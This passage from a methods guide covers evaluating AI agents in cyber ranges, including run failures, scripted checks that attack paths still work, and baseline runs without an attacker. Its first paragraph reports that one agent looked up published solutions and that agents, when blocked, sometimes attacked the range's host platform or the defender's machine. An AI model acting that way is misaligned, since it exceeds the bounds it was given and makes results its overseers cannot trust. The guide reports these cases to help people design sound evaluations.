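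Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent or the users. In another test in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, eight of ten runs with Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because of lost connections or stalled tools. Another run captured 19 of 27 hidden strings, but the agent had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. When defenders blocked them, agents sometimes attacked the platform running the range or the defender's machine. This could happen more often on the monitored versions, so the experimenter has to put the range's infrastructure out of the agent's reach on all eight versions.

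### Two checks before believing a result

The first check is that a known attack still works. A script follows the planted route on every version of the range, with the automatic response switched off so that only a broken path can stop it. Checking that machines and services are running is not enough. Of the 200 candidate ranges Jiang and colleagues examined, 190 passed such checks, but their guided agent completed the whole attack on only 120, even after retries. On a range with simulated users, the script should run at several points in the simulated day, because a path that works at 10:00 may be broken by 15:00. It should also be repeated throughout the experiment, like the daily tests that Nyberg and colleagues introduced after Lore had silently failed.

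The second check is to run each version several times without an attacker and record the alerts. These runs show how much normal activity varies, so the experimenter can investigate any later run that differs by far more than that. On the monitored versions, they also show how often the automatic response interrupts innocent work. If it cuts off the sales clerk's workstation on three of ten ordinary mornings, about 30% of attacks could lose their foothold even if the agent did nothing to trigger the response.

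A run without an attacker cannot reveal a missing alert, because the experimenter expects no alerts. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, the alert for connections to other parts of the network never reached the defenders during the evaluation. An early version of their command to isolate a machine also stopped that machine from sending alerts. The experimenter can catch such faults by repeating the scripted attack with the response switched on and comparing the alerts with the script's record of each step.
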